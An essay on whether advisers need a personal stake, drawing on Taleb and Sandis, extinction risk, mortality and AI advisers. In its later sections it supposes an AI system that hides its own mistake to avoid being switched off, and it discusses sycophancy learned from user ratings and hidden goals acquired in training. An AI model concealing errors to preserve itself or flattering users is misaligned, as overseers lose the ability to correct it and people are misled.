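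This result assumes that the imitator doesn't mind risk and that the strategy costs him almost nothing. A cautious person might decide against it, although Foster and Young point out that he could spread the risk over several funds. The published version, Foster and Young (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their results alone. Investors also need to see what the managers are doing with the money.

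Taleb and Sandis say that nothing can replace exposure to loss when an adviser can hide risks from his client. They may be right, but the client can sometimes make risks harder to hide by having the adviser show his work. The minister in charge of nuclear waste could hire a second geologist to check the first one's calculation. He would probably learn more from that check than from asking the first geologist for a deposit she would lose if she were wrong.

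### What Taleb and Sandis concede

Taleb and Sandis count reputation as exposure, so they don't require every adviser to bet money. A surgeon who makes visible mistakes, for example, loses future income. They think reputation isn't enough when an adviser's gains outweigh the damage to his reputation, or when he can shift the blame. They mention officials who make a decision once and whose mistakes do harm much later, when nobody can trace it to them. Almost everyone who advises on a nuclear waste site fits that description.

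They also make a sensible exception for people who have no need for what they sell. A helicopter mechanic should be ready to fly in the machines he repairs, but the maker of a cancer drug doesn't have to take it unless he is ill.

Taleb and Sandis describe exposure as necessary but not sufficient. They cite research by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest too much of their own wealth in their companies, and who end up taking more risk because they are exposed. An executive who is sure of success sees his stake as a chance to get rich, so it doesn't deter him. Taleb and Sandis reply that executives who misunderstand risk are at least more likely to ruin themselves. That filters them out, but it doesn't help the employees and shareholders who are ruined along with them. Evidence on exposed advisers is needed to judge how common such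 cases are.

Taleb and Sandis allow that a person can have skin in someone else's game by voluntarily accepting a loss for another's benefit. They call people who do this heroes and saints, and they count future generations among those who can benefit. So a childless adviser can accept a risk of loss on behalf of people who will live long after her.

This concession weakens the link between exposure and being right. Suppose a geologist resigns from a well-paid job to warn the public that a waste site will leak in the year 5000. Her sacrifice is good evidence of goodwill, arguably better than having grandchildren, since she made it for strangers. But she loses her salary whether or not the site leaks, so she faces no extra penalty if her calculation is wrong, and no failure will ever remove her from the profession. Aristotle would say that she has shown goodwill and good character, which leaves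 open whether she has good sense.

### Extinction

The rule has most trouble with disasters that can happen only once. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom argued that people learned to handle other dangers, such as poisonous food, car crashes and epidemics, by trial and error because these happened many times, but nobody can learn about human extinction this way.

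Filtering depends on trial and error, so it can't work for extinction risks either. A crash removes a bad driver and leaves others on the road, but extinction would remove careful and careless advisers together, along with everyone they advised. Until it happens, everyone who says that it won't happen yet has a perfect record, so their records can't help a listener choose between them.

Taleb seems to recognise this. In another passage that Kling quotes, he says that a system without skin in the game will eventually blow up and repair itself that way, and then adds, "If it survives." According to the New York Journal of Books' review of the same book, *Skin in the Game*, he thinks that no benefit can compensate for a risk of ruin. This is a reason to avoid anything that could cause extinction, whoever recommends it. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener reaches a similar conclusion about rare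 catastrophes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He argues that the best reason to take precautions in advance is people's inability to learn from experience, rather than their uncertainty.

The threat of a penalty deters people only if someone can still impose it after the harm is done. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that a large enough AI catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible or destroy the courts, so the threat of damages can't deter companies from risking one. He proposes punishing them for near misses instead.

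In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. The company would therefore split $2 billion in punitive damages among the victims, paying each $20 million on top of the $100,000. Taleb and Sandis should like the principle of penalizing people for the risks they take with others, even when the worst doesn't happen, since they think a reckless driver who hits nobody is as much to blame as one who kills a pedestrian.

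Near misses could also help filter out careless people. If the same carelessness causes small and large accidents, the small ones might ruin these people before they can do anything worse. But Weil concedes that his plan won't work well if small accidents are unlikely to happen first, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent a catastrophe. He sees no strong reason to expect either.

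Another solution is to pay in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy the world (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. At a real interest rate of 2%, Yudkowsky should find those terms attractive only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is more than about 35%. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn must pay back $500 if the world survives.

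These bets show that a forecaster of extinction can have a personal stake in being right, but they mainly put the pessimist's money at risk. Yudkowsky owes $200 if he is wrong, whereas Caplan, if wrong, loses only the use of $100 for the few years before he dies. False reassurance would be by far the worse mistake, yet this kind of bet hardly penalizes it.

No artificial penalty is needed to expose advisers to the risk of extinction, but everyone else is exposed to it too. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, Bostrom recounts, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That would have killed everyone who advised on the test and their families, along with everyone else on Earth, so a rule that admits only exposed advisers would have excluded no one.

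An adviser can also be exposed to a risk without having a stake aligned with everyone else's, because fear of death will make her reject only what is too dangerous for her personally. Suppose a scientist would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and expects a $100,000 bonus if an experiment goes ahead. If she thinks only of herself, she will recommend it even if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If the world's 8 billion people all valued their lives as she does, they would together pay $8 trillion to avoid that risk. She bears one 8-billionth of the loss, so for her interests to match everyone else's, she should get no more than one 8-billionth of the gain.

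### Harms centuries away

Nobody alive today is exposed to a disaster several centuries away. Taleb and Sandis's rule, taken literally, would disqualify everyone from advising on it, including people with young children, unless harm to their distant descendants counts as a stake.

A government could ask its advisers to bet on something they could live to see. It might bury test pieces of copper at the site and ask each geologist to stake €50,000 on how far they will have corroded by 2046. The eighty-year-old might not live that long, but a colleague of forty probably would, and he would lose his stake if he had misunderstood the groundwater. The result would be useful only to the extent that twenty years of corrosion can predict 10,000. The government still wouldn't learn whether people will be drilling there in the year 7000.

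Where nobody can make advisers share the losses from bad advice, Taleb and Sandis recommend changing the system so that mistakes do less damage. For nuclear waste, that could mean using several small sites instead of one, or keeping the canisters retrievable for a few generations. Either might be a good idea, but the minister would still have to decide whose advice to trust on how to do it.

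## The case for advisers who can die

Every human adviser will die, whatever else she stands to lose. Some people have thought this makes her a better judge of what matters. Psalm 90 asks God to teach people to count their days so they may become wise, and several modern philosophers have argued that human life has the value it does partly because it ends. If they are right, and if only mortals can understand that value, people should be wary of an immortal's advice on how to live or what future to aim for.

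Until recently, requiring advisers to be able to die could have excluded only gods. People now also ask AI systems for advice, and these systems aren't alive, so they can't die as a person does.

### Williams and the woman who was 42 for 300 years

The English philosopher Bernard Williams took the title of his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is a singer whose father gave her an elixir of life in the sixteenth century. She stopped aging at 42 and is now 342. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She refuses another dose and dies.

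Williams held that death is normally an evil, but *Should I Choose to Never Die?* also quotes his view that "immortality would be, where conceivable at all, intolerable". His argument starts from what he called categorical desires, which Against Professional Philosophy's *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) describes as unconditional. Someone who expects to be alive next week wants not to have toothache then, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive, whereas her desire to finish writing a book does. Death is bad for her because it frustrates categorical desires such as finishing the book.

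An immortal would sooner or later run out of categorical desires, the desires that give her a reason to go on living. If her character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or abandon every such desire that a person like her could have. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, it is unclear why she should want that later person's life as a continuation of her own.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" that Williams had overlooked pleasures people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again. But she can go on enjoying food, music, sex or prayer indefinitely if she spaces them out. Whether an endless life becomes boring would then depend on who is living it. Fischer seems right about boredom, but someone who enjoys these pleasures forever might still have nothing she is trying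 to achieve.

Neither philosopher asked whether Makropulos would make a good adviser. She has watched people make major decisions for three centuries, so she may well have the good sense on Aristotle's list. She lacks goodwill, because she no longer cares what happens to anyone. But her indifference took a long time to develop, and at 100 she might have been an excellent adviser. Williams's argument gives people a reason to distrust an adviser who has stopped caring, which they can often notice without knowing the adviser's age.

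### Jonas on being able to die and having to die

The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished two meanings of "mortal" in his 1991 Amsterdam lecture "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (Jonas, 2009, in Portuguese). Calling a creature mortal means both that it can die at any moment, which is the burden, and that it must die in the end, which is the blessing.

Jonas traced the burden of mortality to metabolism. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism has needs because it dies if it stops taking in and expelling matter. Jonas argued that a creature clings only to what it could lose, and that by clinging to its life it treats that life as worth having. He speculated that value may have entered an indifferent universe only through mortality. He also thought that things can be worthwhile only to a creature that feels.

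He then asked whether feeling is worth the suffering that comes with it. He suspected there is more misery than happiness in the world, but he wanted the people who suffer most to answer. He would ignore the votes of the fortunate and count those of the wretched double. Since even the wretched rarely choose to die, he concluded that they find being conscious worthwhile.

Here Jonas gave more weight to testimony from people who were more exposed. That is reasonable for this question, because someone in great pain knows things about living with it that a comfortable person doesn't. It would not be a reason to give extra weight to a sick geologist's opinion about groundwater.

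The blessing of mortality is that the old make room for the young. Jonas borrowed the word "natality" from his friend Hannah Arendt to describe how new people keep being born and seeing the world for the first time. Older people have found their answers and settled into their habits, so without newcomers there would soon be no new ideas.

Jonas tested the wish for immortality against the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels*. When Gulliver first hears of them, he thinks their country is lucky to have such a store of experience and wisdom, but they turn out to be wretched and remember only what they learned in youth and middle age. Jonas thought Swift had spoiled the thought experiment by making them senile, so he imagined immortals who stay healthy. Because their brains would still have limited room, they would have to either forget their past, and with it who they were, or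 live in the past and lose touch with the present. Jonas said the art he had grown old with still moved him, but contemporary art was foreign to him.

This is a good argument against relying on the same advisers for ever, but mortal advisers fall behind too, as Jonas had. The argument lends credibility to a student of twenty but not to the eighty-year-old geologist. A government can also bring in new advisers without waiting for the old ones to die, by appointing them for fixed terms.

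Jonas concluded only that people may need to know their time is limited to make their days count. His American publisher went further in summarising the essays in *Mortality and Morality* (Jonas, 1996), tracing our responsibility to safeguard humanity's future to our mortality. Even that claim is about who has the duty, and it leaves open who knows best how to carry it out.

### Knowing what a mortal life is worth

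Two other philosophers have extended the argument. In "Mortal Immortals" (1989), Martha Nussbaum argued that some virtues depend on the possibility of death. A brave soldier risks his life for something worthwhile, and a Greek god, who can't be killed, can't be brave in that way. Martin Hägglund argued in *This Life* (2019) that people care only about what they believe they could lose, and that someone certain of living for ever would never feel an urgent need to do anything with their time.

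If all of this is true, an immortal's life would lack some of what makes a human life valuable, but the immortal might still know what that was. People often understand goods and harms they can't experience. A male obstetrician can know a great deal about what women fear in childbirth, mainly because women have told him. A god who can't be brave could still recognise bravery in a soldier.

The argument excludes immortal advisers only if we add the premise that nobody can grasp the value of a limited life without having one. This may be partly true, since someone who has never been short of time might know that dying people abandon some of their plans but misjudge which ones. But a listener could test that by asking the immortal to predict what dying people will regret, then asking dying people.

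A person also does not need to be mortal to care about something that can be lost. An immortal mother could lose a mortal daughter and would have to live with the loss for ever.

### Advisers that don't care

All human advisers are mortal, so a minister can't use mortality to choose between them, but he might use it to choose between the geologist and an AI system. Critics say that AI systems don't care about the outcome, can't be held accountable for their advice and lack practical wisdom. These objections are separate, so one might not apply to a system even if the others do.

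In 1979, the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding ordinary language requires a concern for one's own life that computers don't have. Jonas's account suggests that they lack it because they have no needs and nothing to cling to. Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, adds that chatbots, unlike people, don't change their answers to protect their self-esteem or to feel safe in a group.

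This objection doesn't apply to arguments. If a system produces a corrosion calculation, the geologist can check it as she would check a student's. The objection doesn't always rule out trusting testimony either. A thermometer has no stake in whether a patient has a fever, but nurses trust its reading because somebody has tested it.

Unlike a thermometer, a good adviser also mentions things nobody thought to ask about. A geologist who wants the site to be safe has a reason to look for hazards missing from the official survey, and may tell the minister about an old mine shaft. Whether an AI system mentions the shaft depends on its training and on what it can look up, so a minister would need to test it on cases like that one as well as on the questions he already knows to ask.

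### Advisers that can't answer for their advice

Stein thinks a chatbot doesn't really assert anything, because to assert something is to become accountable for it. A calculator that displays 4 has no such obligation to anyone. His example of accountability is a shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and then sells someone a loaf. She owes people an explanation, and if she does it often enough, her sign will stop meaning anything.

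*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) makes a more practical version of the complaint. A language model has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone builds a separate store for it. If it gave harmful advice yesterday, it has no memory of that today and no commitment to do better, so a claim that it has promised not to repeat the mistake is empty. Bertina and Shakeri admit that the companies running these systems often keep records and that a model's training has a history too. But responsibility for any answer is divided among the model's developers, the company that sells the service, the regulators and the user, and each can blame the others.

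They would therefore bar language models from advising independently on matters such as mental health and high-stakes legal or financial decisions, and allow them only to assist a qualified human. They cite an earlier experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' replies. People rated ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, but most still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

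Hammurabi's code suggests an answer to the problem of scattered responsibility. It punished the builder when a house fell down, and the part reprinted in modern collections doesn't require proof of exactly what he did wrong. A government could likewise make one company liable for an AI system's advice, even if nobody can explain why the system produced a particular sentence. The company would then have something to lose, although liability is a weaker deterrent for any adviser who can't pay for a very large disaster. This wouldn't satisfy Stein, because the system itself still wouldn't be accountable, but a minister who wants protection from bad advice may not mind that.

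### Advisers without practical wisdom

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry but not wise about how to act. This practical wisdom, as he called it, requires knowledge of particular situations, which people gain by living through many of them. An AI system has read about more situations than anyone could live through, but it hasn't had to act in them or live with the results.

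The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises a related worry in *The AI Mirror* (2024), comparing AI systems to mirrors that reflect what people have already said and done. If she is right, these systems should do worst on questions unlike any people have faced before, such as how to warn the inhabitants of the year 7000 not to drill. Human advisers have no experience of that either, so a minister would need to find out whether they do any better.

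This objection is to advisers that have never lived, and it has little to do with mortality. If wisdom comes from experience, a woman who had lived for three centuries should have more of it than anyone else, at least until her memory was full.

### An adviser without a stake as an ideal

Other philosophers see the lack of a stake as an advantage. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser modelled on an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and takes nobody's side. According to *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), the adviser would start from the user's stated values and work out what they imply in a given situation. Giubilini and Savulescu describe the adviser as an expert "more informed and more capable of information processing" than any human moral expert.

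An adviser of this kind wouldn't need to know from experience what makes a life worth living, because its users would tell it. If a minister said that he cared equally about every citizen but preferred a site far from his own constituency, the system could point out that his choice exposes twice as many people to risk. It would have no constituency or grandchildren to protect, and no reputation built on forty years of defending granite.

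The proposal can remove the adviser's bias but not the minister's. If he says that he cares only about his own valley, an adviser that works from his values will help him send the waste to someone else's. It will represent the interests of people living in the year 7000 only if he mentions them.

Erler and Müller also describe a proposal by Lara and Deckers (2020) for an AI system that would question its user, as Socrates did, until the user had thought his decision through. The user would have to find his own reasons, so he would depend less on trusting the system.

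### Stakes that belong to someone else

An AI system with no stake in an outcome may still work for a company that has one. Erler and Müller warn that a seller could program its adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the seller or its business partners. The geologist who owns shares in the drilling firm has a conflict of interest that the minister can ask about. If the firm built the AI system, its answers could favour drilling as strongly as the geologist's, even though the system gains nothing.

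Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Bertina and Shakeri explain that developers adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' answers. People tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them, so models often become sycophantic and endorse what the user believes, even when it is wrong. Hobbes would have recognised this problem from royal courts, although a courtier, unlike a model, flatters for personal gain.

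Suppose a system is as reliable as the geologist, so its approval should raise a minister's confidence that a site is safe from 50% to 75%. Now suppose he mentions that he hopes to approve the site, and this makes the system call an unsafe site safe 60% of the time instead of 30%. It still calls a safe site safe 90% of the time, so its approval is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe site as for an unsafe one, and should raise his confidence only to 60%.

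A system might also have acquired another goal in training that neither its developer nor its users know about. It would then have something like a stake of its own, which the minister couldn't discover by looking up who owns the company.

Erler and Müller suggest that independent bodies could certify artificial advisers, as they already do for financial advisers in Norway, and that the systems should always give detailed reasons. The lack of memory that Bertina and Shakeri complain about also makes some tests easier. The geologist would notice if the minister repeated a question, but the minister could ask a system the same question a hundred times, hinting half the time that he wants the site and half the time that he doesn't, and compare the answers.

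### Do people need reasons from a machine?

An adviser's stake matters less if listeners check the reasons the adviser gives. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether reasons affect how people take moral advice. The preprint appeared in January 2025, but they ran the experiment online in May 2023 and analysed answers from 1,269 people.

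The researchers asked each person whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing him but saving five people. Before answering, each person read advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. The advice was either for or against pushing the stranger, came with or without ChatGPT's reasons, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", which made eight groups. The table gives the percentage of each group who thought it right to push him.

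| Adviser named | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, and adding reasons changed that effect very little. When the advice came with reasons, the gap between the two recommendations was 57 percentage points for the moral advisor and 43 for ChatGPT. But for each recommendation, Krügel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the four groups that received it, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest one.

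Krügel and colleagues also asked people to rate the advice and the adviser from 0 to 6. Among those who followed advice that came with reasons, people who thought it was from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority (2.79 against 3.19) but found the same advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people took the advice because they were glad of any way out of a hard dilemma, then looked for a way to justify it. Another possibility is that people expected little from a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

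ChatGPT wrote the advice that this experiment attributed to a human adviser, so the results don't show whether a real person would have given better advice. The participants also had nothing to lose, and they might have examined the reasons more closely if their own children had been on the tracks. Krügel and colleagues note that later versions of ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to recommend either choice.

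Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who thinks an adviser's circumstances don't matter if she gives reasons. These listeners seem to have accepted the recommendation on trust from an adviser with no stake, whether or not it came with reasons.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Jonas's account suggests that threatening an AI system with a penalty or with being switched off wouldn't by itself make it care. He pointed out that even a diamond can be shattered, so being destructible isn't enough to make something mortal in his sense. A system would have to keep acting to stay in existence, and feel something, before its continued existence could matter to it.

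Penalties could still filter out bad advisers, because a government can stop using a system that keeps getting things wrong, whether or not the system cares. Deterrence is harder because it works only on something that wants to avoid the penalty. Stein argues that correcting a chatbot is more like repairing a faulty machine than punishing a person. He thinks human sanctions work because they ultimately rest on the threat of exclusion from the group and of death.

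If a system had a lasting memory and acted on what it remembered, it could have a record to live up to, which would answer part of Bertina and Shakeri's objection. They could still complain that nobody knows which of the companies involved should pay for a mistake. Stein would still object, since he holds that a machine is by definition not a person and can never be accountable. But if a machine did have interests and could keep its promises, it would be odd to settle the matter by definition. The objection about practical wisdom would remain, because a system would not learn how people live from the threat of being switched off, though it might from years of advising them and seeing the results.

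A system with interests of its own would also have a new motive to hide its mistakes. Suppose it helps choose the waste site, discovers ten years later that it made a serious mistake, and knows the government will switch it off if anyone finds out. If it wants to go on existing, it has a reason to keep quiet, as a human official would. Its stake would be in appearing right, even if that left the people living above the site drinking unsafe water.

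## The case that an adviser's life is irrelevant to the reasons given

People who think an adviser's life is irrelevant to her reasons usually start from the fact that anyone who can follow a calculation may find a mistake in it without knowing who had a motive to hide it. An AI system that wanted to stay switched on might hide a mistake, and so might a geologist who wanted to keep her job, but in both cases the mistake is in the calculation.

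Suppose the geologist, who has no children, argues that the wall of a copper canister is 50 millimetres thick and that groundwater at the site removes at most 0.002 millimetres a year. She concludes that the wall will lose at most 20 millimetres in 10,000 years, so corrosion won't break it open. If a father of three gives the same argument, the copper will corrode at the same rate. If the true rate is 0.006 millimetres a year, water will get in after about 8,300 years, whichever of them gave the argument. Somebody who rejects the argument from her because she is childless, but accepts it from him, has to believe that the truth of a statement about copper depends on who makes it.

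In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) calls arguments "speaker-neutral." Once an adviser has shared her reasons, they belong to her listeners as much as to her. Neither insults nor her expertise can change whether her argument is valid.

### "You don't have to go there"

The circumstantial ad hominem fallacy is rejecting a claim because of the claimant's interests or situation. The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is no reason to believe or doubt the structure, which chemists accepted because it explained how benzene behaves.

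In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis made fun of people who dismiss an argument because of who makes it. He imagined a boy who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis thought people should show that somebody is wrong before they explain why he went wrong.

*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) illustrates a common form of the exclusion thesis with a Dutch family in December 1990. A retired major general says that the Netherlands should send ground troops to the Gulf, and his grandson answers, "You don't have to go there." The grandson means that his grandfather has too little to lose to be worth arguing with, not that he is lying or profiting from the war. Pericles made a similar complaint about men without sons.

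In 1986, Margaret Thatcher said she found nothing moral in supporters of sanctions against South Africa, with their good salaries and inflation-proof pensions, proposing to put hundreds of thousands of black people out of work. The political theorist Steven Lukes called this the "Discredit the Non-Victim" argument. He objected that it would stop most people from taking a moral stand on many issues, and that politicians have a duty to do so on issues like this one. He also cited evidence that the likely victims widely supported sanctions.

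Thatcher's rule that only potential victims may argue about sanctions would have disqualified her too. She would neither have lost a job in Johannesburg because of sanctions nor have had to live under apartheid without them. The rule also suggests asking the potential victims what they think, and she would have disliked their answer.

Krabbe and Walton conclude that the grandson's reply is always a fallacy in a serious attempt to settle a disagreement by argument, because it ends the discussion instead of advancing it. They don't object to it as a joke. The general could grin and go back to the pros and cons of sending troops.

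### When an interest is worth mentioning

Douglas Walton, who spent much of his career on ad hominem arguments, thought many of them were reasonable. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he returns to one of his standard examples, in which a mother tells her child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child points out that she smokes. The child would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless, since her habit has no bearing on what smoke does to lungs, but he could reasonably conclude that she may not be sincere. She could answer that she has tried to stop and can't, which is another reason for him not to start.

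Walton suggests questions to ask about any such attack. The two that matter most here are whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes that her credibility is in doubt or that what she said is false. A speaker's interest can be a reason to doubt her credibility, but not a reason to conclude that what she said is false.

Krabbe and Walton apply the same approach to a conflict of interest. Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. They think Bob's remark is a fair contribution, especially if Wilma hadn't mentioned her board seat. She could answer it by citing an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion. But if listeners treat the remark as settling the matter, she can't say anything about acid rain without being dismissed, because if she had called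 it a serious problem, a critic could have called her a hypocrite for working in the coal industry.

Wilma can answer Bob by producing evidence about acid rain, but evidence about the Gulf can't change the fact that the general is too old to be sent there.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock goes further than Walton and argues that the textbook fallacy hardly ever occurs. His example is a climate scientist who told an audience in 2005 that most critics of climate predictions had backers with a lot to lose from a change of policy. When Hitchcock asked him afterwards what he had meant, the scientist agreed that it was a warning to check the critics' arguments carefully, not a proof that they were wrong. Hitchcock may be right that most people mean no more than this, but anyone who applied the strong form of the exclusion thesis to arguments would commit the textbook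 fallacy.

Aikin adds that even when an adviser gives an argument, listeners rely on her honesty more than they may realise, because they may not be able to follow every step and she may have left something out. On Aikin's campus, young adults carrying book bags are probably students, but that inference is much weaker if they are also wearing visitor badges. Similarly, the corrosion argument might fail if the geologist had tested twelve groundwater samples and reported only ten. Aikin thinks someone who gains if a policy goes ahead, and loses nothing if it fails, may need double-checking even when her data look good.

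The minister can therefore use the adviser's circumstances to decide how hard to look for missing samples, but not to work out what the samples contain. Once he has all twelve results, he can disregard her circumstances.

### Taleb's trading record

Nassim Taleb, who with Sandis advised people to ignore forecasters with no money at stake, later faced a similar demand himself. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, described "superforecasting" as a masquerade. Superforecasting is a research programme, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that used forecasting tournaments to find people unusually good at predicting political events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the public could inspect their data, and challenged Taleb's side to be "equally transparent" about how well its own investments against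 rare disasters had performed.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) refused to accept one fund's record as a test of their mathematical claim, and called it unscientific to ask for it. They added in a footnote that qualified investors could see the fund's returns. But their main reply was that a mathematical claim doesn't depend on a trading record, which is what people who think an adviser's stake is irrelevant would say.

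A reader can check the claim without knowing anyone's investments. Let *P* be the chance that a disaster kills more than *K* people. Tournament forecasters estimate numbers like *P*, but a government also needs to know how many deaths to expect from disasters of that size. That number is *K* × *P* plus an extra term for how far above *K* the deaths may go. In a standard model of extreme events, the chance of more than *x* deaths shrinks in proportion to *x* to the power of −*α*. If *α* is greater than 1, the expected number of deaths from disasters above *K* is then

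*K* × *P* × *α*/(*α* − 1).

Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people this year. If *α* is 3 for one and 1.1 for the other, the expected deaths are 15,000 and 110,000. A forecaster who got both probabilities exactly right couldn't tell from them which danger was worse. Taleb and colleagues put *α* below 1 for pandemics, where the formula no longer applies and the model's average is infinite. The real average can't be infinite, since there are only about 8 billion people, but the model's result means that the largest pandemics can dominate the estimate.

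Tetlock and colleagues had a good reply that also didn't depend on whether anyone had money at stake. Taleb's side wants strict precautions against some dangers but admits that other alarms are frivolous. Telling them apart requires judging how improbable a frightening story must be before people can ignore it, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone could do that without estimating probabilities. They concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can judge very rare events.

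The challenge about trading records was irrelevant to the mathematics. It made more sense as a reply to the word "masquerade", which Tetlock and colleagues thought some readers would take as an accusation of fraud. Someone accused of dishonesty can reasonably point out that he publishes his results and ask whether his accuser does the same.

Taleb and colleagues then asked why, if the forecasters are so good, "aren't they so rich?" This resembles the demand they had just rejected, but they could defend it because a forecaster claims to have a skill and past results are evidence of skill, whereas a proof doesn't need a track record. Wealth is still a poor measure of forecasting skill, because someone who correctly predicts that a dictator will survive the year may find nobody to bet against. Tetlock and colleagues had more direct evidence. They report that on more than 400 questions over four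 years, their average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of their competitors, who included intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

### Advice from the dead

People often take advice from the dead, who have nothing to lose if it fails. Taleb and Sandis took their favourite rule from Hammurabi, who died more than 3,700 years ago. A general can learn about overconfidence from Thucydides, and a minister can learn from Hobbes how to question his advisers. If only people with something to lose were worth hearing, *Leviathan* would have become useless as advice when Hobbes died in 1679, even though its text stayed the same.

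A defender of the exclusion thesis could reply that these authors had a lot to lose when they wrote. Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in exile after a civil war. That might be a reason to think he was serious, but his stake was in seventeenth-century England, so a minister who uses the book to choose a waste site is taking advice from someone with no stake in the result.

Another possible reply is that old books have been tested by surviving, even though their authors can no longer suffer for being wrong. In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb gives more credit to ideas that have survived for a long time. Survival is some evidence that a book is useful, because people tend to stop copying books they find useless. But Plato's proposal to abolish the guardians' families has survived for as long as Aristotle's attack on it, so a reader has to look at their reasons to choose between them.

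People also accept testimony from the dead. Historians rely on Thucydides' description of the plague in Athens, partly because he says he caught it himself and saw others suffer from it. His experience makes him credible, and it doesn't matter that he can no longer catch the plague.

Every adviser on the long-term future will be dead by the time anyone knows whether the advice was good. For example, someone may have to write a warning for people who find a nuclear waste site in the year 7000. If those people can read it, they would do better to test the rock for radiation than to ask whether the author had a personal stake in the future, such as children.

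### The impartial spectator

Some philosophers have argued that a stake makes people judge worse. Aristotle observed in the *Politics* that most people are bad judges when their own interests are involved. Adam Smith illustrated this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how uncertain life is, and sleeps soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day.

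Smith believed that hardly anyone would let all those people die to save his own finger, even though losing the finger would upset him much more than their deaths. He explained this by saying that people learn to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. When two people's interests conflict, he thought, we can compare them properly only from the position of a third person with no particular connection to either.

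The grandmother whose grandchildren live above the country's best rock is like Adam Smith's man, who would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger tomorrow but sleep soundly after an earthquake destroyed China. She may care about people in the year 7000, but they are as remote to her as China was to him, and she will lie awake over her grandchildren. Her stake makes one part of the decision feel more important without making her any better at comparing that part with the rest.

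The American philosopher Roderick Firth used the spectator to define right action in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly, including what each person affected would go through. He is also disinterested and dispassionate, meaning he has no special concern or emotion about any particular person or thing, though he can still care about human welfare in general.

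A real adviser with no stake meets only some of Firth's requirements. She may be ignorant, or unable to imagine what a leak would be like for the farmer. Firth's account therefore supports an adviser who is both impartial and well informed, but the minister may have to choose between someone impartial and someone who knows the valley.

Smith did not always judge other people's reasoning impartially. In a lecture that Hitchcock quotes, he inferred from the Earl of Shaftesbury's letters that the earl had a feeble body, and concluded that he would have found abstract reasoning too tiring. Hitchcock gives Stephen Hawking as a counterexample. Readers can judge how well Shaftesbury reasoned from his books, without knowing anything about his health.

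### Interested witnesses in English courts

English common law long barred people from testifying if they stood to gain or lose money from the verdict, and it barred the parties to a civil case from testifying on their own behalf. Judges feared that such people would lie and that juries would believe them.

The courts had to decide which stakes disqualified a witness, and their distinctions were odd. A man with a small but certain financial interest could not testify, but a mother could testify for her son. An heir could support his father's claim to an estate because he only hoped to inherit it, but someone with a legal right to the same land after the father's death could not. Witnesses sometimes signed away their interest so that they could testify, though this presumably did little to change which side they favored.

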